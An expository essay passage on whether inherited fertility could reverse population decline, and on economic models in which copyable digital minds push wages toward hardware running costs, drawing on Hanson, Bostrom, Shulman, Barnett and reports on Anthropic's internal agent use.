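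The argument works only if people get their consciences mainly from their parents. If each new appeal also persuades children of parents who ignored the last one, restraint can survive even though restrained people have fewer children. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman argued more generally in 1981 that having few children can remain the norm only if the habit spreads between families faster than selection removes it. Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, calls this a race between innovation and selection.

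### How closely children resemble their parents

The simplest evidence compares how many siblings people had with how many children they have. Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, did this for people aged 40 and over in 28 countries and found a median correlation of 0.14, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. In the largest set of surveys, people without siblings had 1.50 children on average, compared with 2.23 for people with five or more. Each extra sibling was associated with about 4 per cent more children, or 3 per cent after Murphy adjusted for education and, in some surveys, churchgoing.

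This link seems to be fairly new. Murphy cites a study of almost 11,000 pairs of married English mothers and daughters between the mid-sixteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, which found a correlation of only 0.02 in their fertility. Collins and Page (2018) suggest in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* that selection had already removed most genetic differences that affected fertility. Contraception and new ways of life may then have made other differences matter, such as how much people want children.

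The link between parents' and children's family sizes isn't stable either. In France it weakened by half between women born in the late 1920s and women born in the 1960s, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* Vogl studied 40 developing countries and found that the link was weak, and often negative, when fertility began to fall. In those generations, women with many siblings tended to be better educated, and better-educated women had fewer children, so women from the largest families were among the first to have small families.

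As fertility fell further, the link became positive. Vogl estimates that in developing countries where women had fewer than three children on average, the link raised average fertility by about 4 per cent. So selection works against the decline, but social change had earlier reversed the differences between families within a single generation.

### Twin and genetic studies

People might have about as many children as their parents did because of genes, upbringing, or a shared religion or level of education. Twin studies try to isolate the effect of genes by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. If identical twins are more alike in how many children they have, genes are probably part of the reason. Heritability is the share of variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences.

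The studies that Collins and Page review mostly put the heritability of fertility in modern populations between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danish women, it rose from near zero before the fertility decline to between 0.4 and 0.5 during it. In low-fertility populations, genes generally explained more of the variation in fertility than siblings' shared upbringing did. Researchers who compared the DNA of unrelated people also found some genetic influence on fertility.

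Murphy's correlations are consistent with these figures. Each parent passes half their genes to a child, so in the simplest genetic model, the correlation between parent and child is half the heritability. A correlation of 0.14 would then imply a heritability of 0.28, although upbringing could produce the same correlation.

These genes might affect personality, the desire for children or the physical ability to have them. Different genes may matter in different countries, and the Danish figures changed greatly within a few decades. A heritability estimate therefore describes one population at one time, and projecting it a century ahead is risky.

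Parents with few children might end up with more grandchildren if they gave each child a better start. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reports that nobody has found evidence of this in modern populations. Collins and Page cite a Danish study in which the 8.8 per cent of a cohort with at least four siblings had 15.1 per cent of the cohort's children. But the cohort was only about 26 when the study ended, so the difference may be partly because people from large families had their children earlier.

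### Projections with and without inheritance

In *What if fertility decline is not permanent?*, Oskar Burger and John DeLong (2016) challenge the common assumption that fertility decline is irreversible. They point out that fertility depends partly on genes and partly on social and ecological conditions.

Collins and Page tried to calculate how much the genetic part matters. The United Nations projections they started from assume that fertility eventually fluctuates around a long-term average in each country. They replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, which predicts how much a trait changes in one generation of selection:

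change in fertility = *h*<sup>2</sup>(*θ* − *f*)

Here *h*<sup>2</sup> is heritability, *f* is the average number of children per woman, and *θ* (theta) is the average number of children in the family that a child comes from. In the earlier example, *f* is 1.6, but *θ* is 2.5 because half of the children come from families with four children.

Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts. This makes *θ* always one more than *f*. They set heritability at 0.3, so fertility rises by 0.3 children per woman each thirty-year generation, whatever its current level.

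| Projection for the end of the century | UN method | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Children per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

According to *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, world fertility in this projection starts to rise again around 2060.

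The rise of 0.3 per generation is hard to believe. It would increase a fertility of 1.8 by about 17 per cent, whereas Vogl measured an effect of only 4 per cent, though in poorer countries. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that the model makes fertility rise continually in every country that has completed its demographic transition, although it did not do so in developed countries over the previous half century. The United Nations has since lowered its central projection to a peak of 10.3 billion, a reduction about as large as the increase that Collins and Page attributed to heritability.

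Collins and Page concede that new ways of life could delay the recovery, but they argue that the people whose share of the population is growing have kept having children despite contraception, careers and higher incomes. Only a different kind of influence could reduce these people's fertility.

In *Correlations in fertility across generations*, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) modelled whether a succession of new influences could keep fertility low. People in their model inherit a preference for a large or small family, but they can adopt a way of life only after seeing it. Eighty per cent start out preferring small families. Once a low-fertility way of life appears, it spreads quickly and fertility falls. But people who still prefer large families have more children, who share their preference, and these families eventually dominate.

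Kolk and colleagues also tried a version in which new ways of life keep appearing and children can differ more from their parents. A family that resisted one low-fertility way of life may then adopt the next, so low fertility can last as long as new ones keep appearing.

Biology may also hinder a recovery. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, argue that a changed balance between mutation and selection is already reducing people's physical ability to have children. If so, people could come to want more children but find it harder to have them.

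### How many children must stay

Arenberg and colleagues show that fertility can be inherited, and some groups can have large families, without the population growing in the long run. Suppose that women in a high-fertility group raise *F* daughters each, and that a share *p* of those daughters also have large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only if

*pF* > 1

For example, women in a religious community might have four surviving children each, two of them daughters. If 60 per cent of the daughters keep to the community's way of life, each woman is replaced by an average of 1.2 women in the next generation (2 × 0.6), and the community grows by a fifth every generation. If only 45 per cent do, each woman is replaced by 0.9 (2 × 0.45), and the community shrinks by a tenth. To keep the community the same size, two thirds of the daughters would have to stay if women had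 three surviving children each, and one third if they had six.

Converts to a high-fertility group may not be enough to stop the population from shrinking. In an example from Arenberg and colleagues, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, 80 per cent of whom also become high-fertility women. Other women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom switch to high fertility. About three quarters of women eventually belong to the high-fertility group, yet the population shrinks by about 1 per cent a generation. The fertility of mothers and daughters would still be strongly correlated.

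Fertility is also falling within high-fertility groups. Arenberg and colleagues looked at how many children women had by age 30 in 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60 per cent of the world's births. The number fell in all but two of them. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, and the number fell in every group. In the United States, religious women still have more children than others, but women born in the 1970s had about 20 per cent fewer children than those born in the 1940s in both groups. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

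This is good evidence against expecting religious people in general to reverse the decline. It is weaker evidence about small, isolated communities, because averages for large groups can hide them. Colleran mentions the Old Order Anabaptists, who often have large families even in low-fertility societies such as the United States. One such community could eventually make the world population grow if it kept *pF* above 1 for long enough. Arenberg and colleagues accept that such a group may yet arise.

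### What selection would add to the Malthusian feedback

Selection changes which types of people make up a population, whereas the Malthusian feedback works even if everyone is alike. If selection raised fertility again, incomes could still rise along with the population, as they did in nineteenth-century England.

The earlier model, in which raising a child takes both goods and time, shows how selection could help to bring the feedback back. The number of children is

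*n* = *γy*/(*ρ* + *τy*)

where *γ* is again the strength of parents' desire for children, and *ρ* and *τ* are what a child costs in goods and in working time. Setting *n* to 1 gives the subsistence income:

*y* = *ρ*/(*γ* − *τ*)

Let *ρ* and *τ* both be 0.25. If *γ* is 0.2, parents have fewer than one child each at any income, so the population shrinks. If selection raises *γ* to 0.3, the population replaces itself at an income of 5 and grows at any higher income. If *γ* reaches 0.5, this subsistence income falls to 1.

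With scarce land and slow technical progress, population growth would then push income down towards this level. Parents with a higher *γ* would still increase in number at incomes where others were dying out, so selection would keep lowering the subsistence income. The Malthusian feedback would cause the crowding, and selection would determine how far income fell before population growth stopped.

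England's history suggests that selection doesn't always wear restraint down. Late marriage kept English births low for centuries, while the fertility of mothers and daughters was almost uncorrelated. If young people took the custom from the society around them, families that followed it less strictly had no lasting advantage. (The figure covers only married women, so it can't show whether staying single ran in families.)

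### How long it would take

Collins and Page find a clear effect within about three generations because they assume heritable differences in fertility exist across the whole population. If growth has to come from one small community, the effect takes far longer.

Suppose the community with four children per woman starts as one woman in a thousand and keeps 60 per cent of its daughters. All other women, including those who leave, average 1.6 surviving children. The total population falls for about fifteen generations, to 8 per cent of its original size. It returns to that size about thirty-two generations after the start, or almost a thousand years at thirty years per generation. Even then, the community is a third of the population, because those who left and their descendants make up the rest.

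The population would then only be back to its starting size. Malthusian conditions would return only if it kept growing until it exceeded what the technology of the time could support. The process is slow largely because each human generation takes about thirty years, a limit that would not apply to minds that can be copied as software.

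## Economic models of minds that can be copied

Raising a child to be a skilled worker takes about twenty years and a great deal of parental time. A copy of a digital mind (a mind that runs on computer hardware) would have all the original's skills from the start. The number of workers could then grow as fast as factories made computers to run them. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) argued that this would push wages back down to subsistence.

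### The lawyer who agrees to a copy

Hanson wrote about emulations, digital minds made by reproducing a particular human brain in software. He supposed that engineers would learn to scan and simulate a brain before anyone understood intelligence well enough to program it from scratch. Emulations would then be the only machines able to do everything a skilled person can, and making them would be very profitable.

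Suppose an emulated contract lawyer doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy will start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might reasonably agree if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers earn far more than that, nobody needs to give the copy money, because it can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist.

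So she will agree to another copy only for some minimum wage or more. As long as lawyers earn more than this, she keeps agreeing, and each new copy competes with the other lawyers, pushing their pay down until it reaches her minimum.

Even if most emulated lawyers found this reasoning repellent and refused to act on it, the few who accepted it could supply the whole market. As long as there are too many of them to collude to keep pay up, pay falls to about the lowest wage that any one of them will take. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though more lawyers are working than ever, and much of the profession consists of copies of one person. Trades in which no emulation has experience are safe only for a while. If the pay is high enough to cover the training, investors can lend a copy the money to learn the trade and then copy the graduate.

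In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and utilities, once engineers have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful ways to tweak their minds.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about digital minds in general in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he assumes that machines able to replace people are cheap, arrive quickly and face little regulation, and that the law protects property. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write that if firms go on producing minds and hardware until one more mind earns only what it costs, wages could fall towards a machine's subsistence level as natural resources run short.

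### Eleven doublings

Suppose that skilled work pays $50 an hour and that running a copy costs $1 an hour, including hardware rent. Anyone who adds a copy makes $49 an hour. Suppose also that pay is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers, as in the earlier farming example. Pay falls to $1, a fiftieth of its starting level, when there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 times as many workers, which takes about 11.3 doublings.

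| Doublings | Workers (multiple of the original number) | Hourly pay | Total output (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $50.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | $25.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | $12.50 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | $6.25 | 8 |
| 8 | 256 | $3.13 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $1.56 | 32 |
| 11.3 | 2,500 | $1.00 | 50 |

At Malthus's rate of one doubling every twenty-five years, 11.3 doublings would take about 280 years. Real populations have responded to income much more slowly, and England's population took more than a century to recover half of a loss.

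Copies could multiply much faster. The research institute Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the number of copies grew at this pace, with each copy needing as much computing power as before, there would be 2,500 times as many after eight and a half years.

Digital minds might also speed up the supply of hardware. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that such minds could design better chips and solar panels and direct robots to do the mining and manufacturing. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks. He bases this partly on how long factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment and partly on the historical trend in growth rates. At one doubling a month, pay in the example would reach $1 within a year.

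Better technology wouldn't raise the copies' pay in the long run, for the same reason that better ploughs didn't raise long-run income in Ashraf and Galor's model. If every worker's output doubles, pay rises from $1 to $2, but adding copies becomes profitable again, and pay returns to $1 once there are four times as many. Cheaper hardware lowers pay permanently. If the running cost falls to 50 cents, pay also falls to 50 cents, again with four times as many copies.

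### Why low birth rates offer no protection

Rising incomes eventually stopped producing larger families, partly because children take up parents' increasingly valuable time. A copy takes hardware but almost none of the original's time, so we can set τ, the time each child takes, to zero in the earlier formula for the number of children, *n* = γ*y*/(ρ + τ*y*). This gives *n* = γ*y*/ρ, where γ is the desire for offspring, so the number of offspring again rises in proportion to income *y*. The hardware cost ρ has also been falling. In Epoch AI's comparison of two Nvidia AI chips, the recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the 2016 P100 after inflation but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing.

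Even this formula understates the difference, because it still depends on somebody wanting offspring. An investor will pay for a copy whenever it earns more than it costs to run, whether or not he cares about it.

Schooling gave parents a reason to have fewer children, but valuable skills would be a reason to make more copies of a digital mind, because it needs to learn a trade only once. If training it costs $1 million, the cost per worker is $1 million for one worker but $1 for a million copies. A software company similarly sells as many copies as it can of a program that was expensive to write.

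Hanson thought human incomes would keep rising as long as the economy grew faster than people could reproduce. Copying minds removes that biological limit on population growth.

### Selection for willingness to work cheaply

If emulations differ in how little they are willing to work for, selection lowers pay further.

Suppose there are 1,000 emulated lawyers, of whom 990 refuse to be copied if the copy would earn less than $20 an hour. The other ten accept any pay that covers the running cost of $1 an hour. At first they all make copies at the same rate. When pay has fallen to $20, there are 6,250 lawyers, and 99 per cent of them are still reluctant. The reluctant lawyers then stop making copies, but the others continue until there are 2.5 million lawyers earning $1 an hour. Although nobody has died or changed their mind, only about one lawyer in 400 is now reluctant, even if every reluctant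 lawyer stays in work.

This kind of selection is slow among humans because children resemble their parents only loosely, but a copy starts with exactly the original's attitudes. Hanson adds that lenders would speed up selection by looking for capable people with the most extreme values, since their copies would be the most likely to repay a loan. He expects copies of the few most willing original emulations to soon make up most of the population. After that, values could change only as fast as individuals change with age or adapt to hard circumstances.

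The amount of selection would depend on how many people were willing to begin with. A comment under *Superintelligence 18*, the next guide in the same series, points out that if many people would accept low-paid copies anyway, it takes little selection to fill the economy with them. In the example, if 500 of the 1,000 lawyers had been willing from the start, the willing share would only have risen from half to nearly all.

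Hanson expects selection to favor emulations that earn the best long-run return on everything they spend, including what they spend on training and leisure. An emulation who made copies because he liked having them around would be numerous for a while, but his copies would use up money that his competitors would invest. Rest that makes a worker more productive would survive, but other pleasures would disappear, as art did among Alexander's rats.

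He also expects emulations to become casual about ending copies, since those unwilling to do so would miss profitable gambles. His blog post *Ems Like Alters?* argues that morality would adapt, because attitudes to death have historically depended on how easily lives could be replaced.

All of this assumes that a mind has a say in whether anyone copies it. If somebody else owns the mind, its willingness to be copied matters much less.

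### How poor the copies would be

James Hughes, a bioethicist, called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book, and the two argued about it by email in 2006. Hughes thought most people would find a world of near-universal unemployment frightening, whatever happened to total wealth. Hanson replied that he was forecasting this world, not recommending it. He said the only way to keep emulations' wages far above the cost of making them would be to prevent most of them from existing.

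Hanson also thought it unclear who would count as poor. The most-copied minds are the poorest if counted individually but the richest if counted as families of copies, because those families have the most members. Biological humans would have much higher incomes than emulations but could still be poorer relative to what they need to live on.

For emulations, as for the human populations described earlier, a subsistence income need not mean misery. In *The Age of Em*, typical emulations work about twelve hours a day, but they don't need to suffer hunger, pain or illness, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings.

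### Hanson's growth model

So far, the price of hardware and the amount of other equipment have been fixed. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, let both change. Output *Y* in his model depends on general technology *A*, labour *L*, ordinary computers *M*, and all other capital *K*, such as factories and training:

*Y* = *AL*<sup>α</sup>*K*<sup>β</sup>*M*<sup>γ</sup>

Labour is the sum of human workers and machine minds that can do anything a person can. Ordinary computers only help workers do their jobs.

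As long as machine minds are too expensive to build, all labour is human, and wages rise with output per person. Cheaper ordinary computers also raise wages, because they make people more productive.

The relationship changes when machine minds become worth building. Write *P* for the price of a computer, *I* for the interest rate and *d* for the rate at which computer prices fall. A computer has to earn its owner the interest on its price and make up for the value it loses each year, a total of *P*(*I* + *d*). Investors can use a computer to run a machine mind or for ordinary computing, and they shift between the two until both earn the same. The wage is therefore

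wage = *P*(*I* + *d*)

If interest rates and the rate *d* stay constant, wages fall exactly as fast as computer prices. Human wages fall at the same rate, since humans compete for the same jobs.

Hanson chose numbers he considered conservative. Labour's exponent α is 0.25, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.02. General technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years. Without machine minds, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. With them, it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months, while wages halve every two years. His equations imply that the number of machine minds then doubles about every ten months.

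The wage is a fixed multiple of *P*, so it always buys the same amount of computing. A falling wage therefore leaves a digital mind that needs only hardware no worse off, but it hurts anyone who has to buy food with that wage.

In a more realistic version of the model, people are much better than computers at some jobs and only slightly better at others. Computers first take over the jobs where people are only slightly better. Each job makes the others more valuable, so wages in the remaining jobs can rise for a long time before they collapse. The change can still be abrupt, and in one of Hanson's examples machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years. Rising wages early in automation are therefore weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

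Hanson defended the seemingly absurd growth rate of 45 per cent a year by citing his own projection from the history of world growth. Its median forecast was that the economy would start to double every one or two years around 2025, which did not happen. He had warned that the forecast was very uncertain. Its failure doesn't refute the growth model, which assumes that machines can replace workers and describes what follows, so it can't be used to predict when they will be able to.

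The order of events has also differed from his scenario. *The Age of Em* assumes that when emulations arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but other AI systems already do paid work. The wage argument also applies to them, since it requires only workers who can do the job and are cheap to copy. The argument about selection for willingness applies less well, because companies don't need their AI systems' consent to run more copies.

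### What biological humans would earn

If a copy does a job for $1 an hour, a human who does it equally well can't charge much more. In Malthus's world, wages could not stay below human subsistence for long. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that this floor disappears when machines can replace people in every task. The number of workers stops growing only when pay reaches the machines' running cost, which may be far below the cost of feeding a person.

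People who own land can still have high incomes when wages are low. In the table above, total output rises 50-fold, and under the square-root formula half of it always goes to landowners. Someone who originally received $50 an hour in wages and $5 in rent ends up with $1 in wages and $250 in rent, while a neighbour who owns nothing goes from $50 to $1. This is the crowding on private land described earlier, with copies as the newcomers.

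Hanson therefore advised people to rely less on wages and more on shares and property, and he thought nearly everyone could end up better off. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, likewise expect full automation to make most people much better off while wages collapse. They published this on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in predicting that most people will benefit.

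Bostrom described a gloomier possible future in which most humans are idle and very poor, living off small savings or state support, in a world full of medicines and pleasures they can't afford. *Superintelligence 18* calls this unlikely if people start with some capital, keep it, and don't have too many children. The last condition matters because a fortune divided among enough heirs leaves each of them poor.

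Bostrom also warned against giving every new mind an income from a common pool. Those who made the most copies would draw the most from it, and the population would grow until resources ran out, as Hardin feared would happen under the welfare state. Making parents pay for their own offspring would avoid this.

### Jobs that only people can do

The forecast that human wages will collapse depends on machines being able to replace people in every job. In Hanson's growth model, if customers prefer a real person for some services, and such work continues to account for 5 per cent of output, human wages rise with the economy again, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

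The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, expects that machines will always leave people something valuable to do. His example is a doctor whose real work is to persuade, motivate and comfort her patients. If he is right, copied minds could earn almost nothing while the doctor still earned a good living.

Barnett rejects a related argument from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by specializing and trading even if one is better at everything. He accepts that people would still find work of some kind. But the principle guarantees only that they would be better off trading than not trading, and their wages may still be too low to buy food.

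### What would stay scarce

Even machines that are perfect substitutes for human workers lower wages only if something else is in short supply. Barnett shows this with the formula *Y* = *AL<sup>a</sup>K<sup>b</sup>*, in which *L* includes machine workers. If machine workers multiply while capital *K* stays the same, each worker has fewer tools and the wage falls. He thinks this could happen at first, because chip factories can expand much faster than other capital, such as railway networks.

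In time, the machines can build more railways. If the two exponents add up to 1, doubling workers and capital together doubles output, and wages stay the same. Wages fall only if production also needs a fixed factor, such as land or energy, so that the exponents add up to less than 1.

How quickly wages fall depends on how much that factor matters. In the earlier example, where land's exponent was 0.5, pay fell from $50 to $1 in about 11 doublings of the workforce. With an exponent of 0.1, and capital keeping pace with the workers, the same fall takes 56 doublings. Since modern economies depend less on land than farming did, human workers would have much longer before their pay fell that far. But the formula holds land's importance constant, and it might grow if vast numbers of machines competed for sites and power.

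In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computing can do all valuable work and nothing essential stays scarce. In the long run, output is proportional to computing and labour, so each added computer contributes as much as the last. A worker's wage settles at the value of the computing power it would take to replace her. More computing doesn't lower this wage, although wages shrink towards zero as a share of income as output grows. As in the earlier case of farmers who can always clear more land of equal quality, the number of copies grows without end and pay never falls to the cost of running a copy.

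So it matters a great deal what the fixed factor would be. A comment under *Ems Like Alters?* suggests that it would be the design of a good emulation. Most of the income would then go to whoever owned the design, which might be the emulations themselves. According to another comment there, expanding into space probably wouldn't help for long. Resources would grow at most with the cube of time, so doubling the time would multiply them by at most eight. A population that doubles at regular intervals would eventually outgrow them.

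New ideas could also offset scarcity, as they do in Jones's model of industrial growth. If copies are as inventive as people, making more of them could raise wages. Barnett thinks this might happen for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

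Another objection is that if machines do all the work for almost nothing, the things people buy should also be almost free. This seems right for haircuts and legal advice, but growing food requires land, which Barnett notes machines could also use to house and power computers. A large enough machine population would bid up the price of land until people could no longer buy enough food with their wages.

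Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He did not derive these figures from his equations. The argument from physical limits supports a fall at some point, but it is little help in judging whether that will happen in the next two decades. The 20-year figure depends on how soon machines can do every job, and on whether capital and new ideas keep up with them.

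### Whether machine work is getting cheaper

Current AI systems are cheap to copy, though none can yet take over every human job. The cost of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a drop of about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five tests of mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

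At Epoch AI's rate, machine work that costs $50 today would cost $1 in about a year and a half. At the slowest rate Gundlach and colleagues report, the same drop would take about two and a half years.

The rate varies widely with the test. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on difficult science questions. The steepest falls were all recent, and Epoch AI doubted that they would last.

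All these figures are for a fixed level of performance, and employers may want a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on tests has come from using more expensive models. If the price per word falls to a tenth but a better model produces twenty times as many words to complete a task, the task costs twice as much as before. Employers also have to pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results, which test prices don't include. The price of a finished task can therefore rise while the price of a given test score falls.

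The running cost in the wage models is the cost of a worker who can do the whole job, so test prices are only a rough guide to it. The quality of the worker also affects how many copies the available hardware can run. *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. But an efficient agent that needs a person to finish its work adds to the demand for human labour and can't drive wages down to its own running cost.

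## Who decides how many copies are made

A copy of a digital mind is worth making as long as it earns more than it costs to run, but someone still has to decide to make it. The decision could rest with a company that owns the copies, the copies themselves, or a government that limits their number. Who decides affects who gets rich as pay falls and whether anyone can stop it from falling.

### What stopping early is worth

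In the earlier example, skilled work first paid $50 an hour, a copy cost $1 an hour to run, and pay was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers. With no limit, copying continues until pay falls to $1. The table compares this with stopping at $2. All amounts are per hour for each original worker, but exclude the original workers themselves, who are by then a tiny part of the workforce.

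| | No limit | Copying stops at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 2,500 | 625 |
| Pay for an hour's work | $1 | $2 |
| Total output | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Landowners' rent | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| Cost of running the copies | $2,500 | $625 |
| Left over | $0 | $625 |

The $625 goes to whoever controls the copying. A single company that owned every copy would stop at 625 copies because no other number is more profitable. If the copies owned themselves and agreed to stop there, each would have $1 an hour to spend on something other than its own hardware. If a government taxed each copy $1 an hour, copying would stop at the same point and the government would collect the $625.

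In all three cases, landowners lose $1,250, twice what the others gain. So unlimited copying, like crowding on private land, is not a collective action failure. A government might still want to stop copying at $2 if it cares more about pay than rent.

### Companies that own the copies

AI companies already work this way. They decide how many copies of a model to run, pay for the hardware and keep the revenue.

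Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures on its own use of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Automatic monitoring screens every action before an agent carries it out, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that it blocked about one action in 47,000. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that agents working interactively with staff in August put in six hours for every hour an employee worked.

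These agents have no income of their own. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine of them worked on a safety research problem for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic paid that cost, roughly $22 an hour, and the agents would have been no richer if the results had been worth ten times as much.

The number of agents depends on how much the company running them chooses to invest. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. From April, that use was worth more than the company spent on staff, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic told investors that devoting computing power to internal use speeds up its development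 and strengthens its lead. A company with that aim may run agents at a loss for years if it expects them to pay off later.

When an owner decides how many copies to make, the process is only partly Malthusian. More copies can still push down the price of work, but their number depends on the owner's expected profit rather than the copies' own income. Similarly, people bred more draught horses when haulage paid well, even though the horses received none of the money.

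At Anthropic, the scarce input so far seems to be human attention. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80 per cent of delays in Claude sessions happen because an agent is waiting for a person. If human attention is the scarce input, another agent adds little unless somebody has time to direct it and check its work.

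Employees who can do this are more like the landowners in the table than the displaced workers. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Beginners may be doing less well, since Wilmers and colleagues found that junior posts had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. These figures come from Anthropic itself, and one fast-growing AI company is a poor guide to employers in general.

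Hardware is scarce too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. While that lasts, some of the gains from copying go to the owners of chips.

Competing companies would keep copying past the point where a single owner would stop. Suppose each company makes the most profitable number of copies given how many its rivals make. In the example, two companies would together make about 1,400 copies, and pay would fall to $1.33. With ten companies, pay would fall to about $1.05, so a few owners are enough to bring it close to running cost.

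Hanson uses the same point to play down the danger of slavery. In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he says that supply and demand determine wages but not whether emulations own themselves, and that slavery brings little profit when wages are close to subsistence. This is true at the end of the process, when an owner in the example earns nothing beyond the cost of running a copy, but at the beginning an owner earns $49 an hour from each copy. If people settle the law on ownership during the expansion, they will do it when owning copies is most profitable.

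### Copies that own themselves

Hanson's emulated lawyer decides whether to copy herself. Her case is fully Malthusian, because the copies' earnings determine how many more are made, and copies that earn less than their running cost stop running. The expansion benefits landowners, lenders and the earliest copies, who earn high pay before the rest arrive.

Copies of the same person might limit their own numbers. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families of copies would decide centrally how many to make, so that they could charge more for their work than it cost to run them and recover what they had spent on training.

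Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes superorganisms as groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for the sake of the group's aims. Such a group could save a worker's mind when she is fresh, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also try out training methods on thousands of copies, keep the copies that turn out best, and delete the rest.

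Since the members share the same aims, none would make extra copies for private gain. The group could limit its numbers and keep its profits without help from the law. But this restraint applies only within the group, and Shulman expects superorganisms to compete with each other and with emulations who care mainly about themselves. Even a modest advantage in productivity would let one perfectly cooperative group outbid others for hardware, until emulations who lived on wages could no longer afford to run.

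In a blog post replying to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson points out that members of a team or firm often share aims, but the people of a nation do so much less. Copies who learn different jobs also become less alike, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. A group that kept returning to the same saved mind would lose much of this learning. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits more cheaply.

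Emulations could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making it. The copy would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay to continue. Such contracts might keep order among the copies, but they would not raise anyone's pay, because an emulation who accepted worse terms could still undercut the rest.

### Claims on public money and votes

Copies that own themselves might also have rights against everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary principles of equality would become very demanding because digital minds could multiply so fast.

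Suppose a fund pays a million people $20,000 a year each. A thousand digital minds arrive with an equal right to the money, and their number doubles every month. After ten months, each payment has fallen by about half. After twenty months, there are more than a billion digital minds and everyone gets $19 a year, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not for a human.

Distributing the money according to need doesn't help the humans. If the same sum could keep a human alive for a day or a digital mind for a year, an official who wanted to do the most good would give it to the digital mind.

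Democracy would face a similar problem if every copy had a vote, because digital minds would soon be an enormous majority and could change both the payments and the property laws. The landowners' rent in the table would then be less secure than it looks.

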